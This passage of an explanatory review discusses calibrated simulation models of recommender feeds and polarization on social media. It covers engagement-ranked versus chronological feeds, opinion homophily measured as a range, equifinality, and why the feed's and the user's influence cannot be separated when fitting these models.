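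The rule against new connections also affects the comparison. A ranked feed in the model can show a user leaders she hasn't recently retweeted, but she never responds to them. The model therefore leaves out any broadening from discovering new accounts, which may make the chronological feed look better than it is. It also leaves out the new follows that Gauthier and colleagues used to explain their results.

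Retweets are also an incomplete measure of attention, since the resident may read the motorists' posts every day without retweeting any. The model contains no opinions, so a fall in segregation doesn't mean that anyone moderated their views. Every simulated month starts again from real data, so the simulation shows the immediate effect of changing the feed, but not whether that effect would grow or fade as users' new choices shaped later feeds.

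### A calibrated model with changing opinions

In *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?*, Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2024) simulate more of the loop. In their model, opinions and follows change from day to day, and a recommender learns from what users retweet. A 2023 preprint, *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, describes how they calibrated the model on French political tweets from autumn 2021.

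The researchers placed each user on a ring of political positions according to whom the user retweeted. When a user retweets someone, the user's position changes by a fixed fraction of the distance between them. This rule fitted the data best among the many formulas their software tried. The chance of retweeting a post fell roughly exponentially with distance, without the sharp limit that bounded confidence assumes. Users drop accounts when disagreement builds up and replace them with friends of friends.

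Chavalarias and colleagues compared a chronological feed with three versions of a recommender that ranks posts by the predicted chance of a retweet. One version used the tone of posts, another used popularity and how often the user had retweeted the author, and the third used all of these.

In a simulated month that began from the real network, the version that used only tone showed users 26% more negative posts than the chronological feed did, but left opinions no more divided. The other two versions divided opinions further, making clusters more uniform inside and further apart. All three versions maximised predicted retweets, so the different outcomes in this simulation depended on the data each version used. This result conflicts with the published abstract's claim that recommenders which seek only to maximise engagement "necessarily lead to a polarization of the opinion landscape".

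The abstract also reports that some users saw up to 300% too much negative content. This is weak evidence against the algorithms, because extreme cases were about as common with a chronological feed. According to the preprint, 3.1% of users with the chronological feed saw a share of negative posts more than 3.5 times the share among all posts from the accounts they followed. With the three algorithmic rankings, 2.6% to 3.6% of users did.

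None of the rankings changed the modularity of the real retweet network. When Chavalarias and colleagues started instead with 25,000 users whose follows were random, within two simulated months the rankings raised modularity above its level with a chronological feed. The researchers suggest that after years of ranked feeds, the real network had little room left to change. This explanation agrees with simulations by Cinus and colleagues, in which recommenders had little effect on communities that were already well separated.

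The calibration can't separate influence from homophily, because Chavalarias and colleagues infer a user's opinion from the accounts she retweets. If she discovers a councillor she has always agreed with and starts retweeting him, the model will record a change in her opinion.

### Homophily as a range of opinions

Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, used the idea of bounded confidence to measure homophily without modelling influence. They placed users' opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the range, or the distance between the two most different opinions, among the people each user replied to or followed. The median range was 0.33 in a Reddit politics forum in May 2018, 0.19 among Italian Twitter users who argued about Covid-19 vaccination, and 0.29 among those who discussed the second US presidential debate of 2020.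 These ranges were narrower than random choices of people would have produced.

A user's contacts can hold a narrow range of opinions that isn't close to the user's own. Luan and colleagues therefore compared each user's real contacts with random ones whose opinions covered an equally wide range elsewhere on the scale. On Reddit, 55% to 58% of users were closer in opinion, on average, to their real contacts than to the random ones, against a benchmark of 50%. In the Twitter follow networks, the figure was generally above 60%.

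Homophily was modest in replies and stronger in follows. Luan and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the tie and to how polarized the topics were. But the datasets also differ in how researchers inferred opinions, from the text of posts in one and from shared links in the other. Replies can be hostile too, which would make homophily look weaker.

The results fit bounded confidence but test it only weakly. Anyone with two or more contacts has a range, even if they don't ignore people outside it. A gradual decline in interest with distance would also produce narrow ranges, although the number of contacts fell steadily with distance for only 3% to 9% of users. Luan and colleagues add that an earlier study of the Reddit data found only limited support for the bounded confidence rule for how opinions change. They also acknowledge that they can't separate users' choices from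 the effects of recommenders.

### Different mechanisms, same fit

A model's good fit doesn't identify the mechanism at work if several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022), in *The drivers of online polarization*, tested three models on data from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab. They compared the simulated relationship between users' opinions and those of their neighbours with the relationship observed on each platform. No model fitted every platform well, and each model fitted a platform almost equally well under many different settings, a problem modellers call equifinality.

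Valensise and colleagues designed a model in which people respond only to neighbours whose opinions fall within a certain window. The researchers interpret this window as an algorithm's filter, whereas bounded-confidence models use a very similar rule to represent the user's own tolerance. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, so the data can't be used to distinguish them. A second model, in which people mostly connect with others who hold similar opinions, also performed well on every platform except Facebook. For Reddit and Gab, the first model's fit depended mainly on users' initial opinions, so it reveals little about how those opinions arose.

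Kozitsin (2021), in *Linking theory and empirics*, reports that his calibrated model could reproduce fragmentation and polarization once he added selective users and a personalization algorithm. This shows that the two together can produce these outcomes, but not that both are necessary for them to occur on a real platform.

Fitting can be difficult even when the model is correct. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) generated data from a version of that model and then tried to recover its settings. They knew everyone's initial opinion, who met whom, and which meetings changed opinions, which made the task easier than it would be with real platform data. They recovered the tolerance almost exactly, but overestimated how far people moved at each meeting by 10% to 15%. When they estimated both settings together, very different pairs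 of values sometimes fitted almost equally well.

This ambiguity can change what a model predicts about an intervention. In a simplified case of the Exposure-Engagement model, the resident's feed depends only on her own history. Two leaders post equally often, and last month she retweeted one of them nine times and the other once. The feed then shows her 9^β times as many posts from the first, and she is 9^δ times as likely to retweet each of them. Her retweets therefore split in the ratio 9^(β + δ) to 1, which determines β + δ but not the separate values. If she splits her retweets nine to one again this month, the sum is 1. A chronological feed would remove the effect of β and leave a ratio of 9^δ to 1.

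| Feed's part, β | User's part, δ | Ratio now | Ratio with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 9 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 9 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

The real ambiguity is probably smaller, because the full Italian data contain more information, including how total retweets vary between users, and most fitted parameters stayed fairly stable from month to month. But the ranges Pisani and colleagues report for their simulations leave out uncertainty about the parameters, so they don't show how much ambiguity remains.

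Records of how individuals change can rule out more explanations than a snapshot of everyone's opinions. *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces* (2020) presents a method for finding the rules of influence that make users' recorded behaviour most likely. *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model* (2026) reconstructs such rules from a year of observed opinion changes. Records of behaviour or opinion changes don't show whether a user saw a post because of a recommender or because of a friend, unless they also include what appeared in her feed and why.

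*Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025) recommends testing a calibrated model on different but comparable data. For recommenders, the most useful data would come from before and after a platform changed its ranking. Researchers could fit competing models to the data from before the change and publish their predictions before looking at the data from after it. Models that fitted the earlier data equally well could make different predictions, just as the rows of the table differ, and comparing those predictions with the later data would show which was closest.
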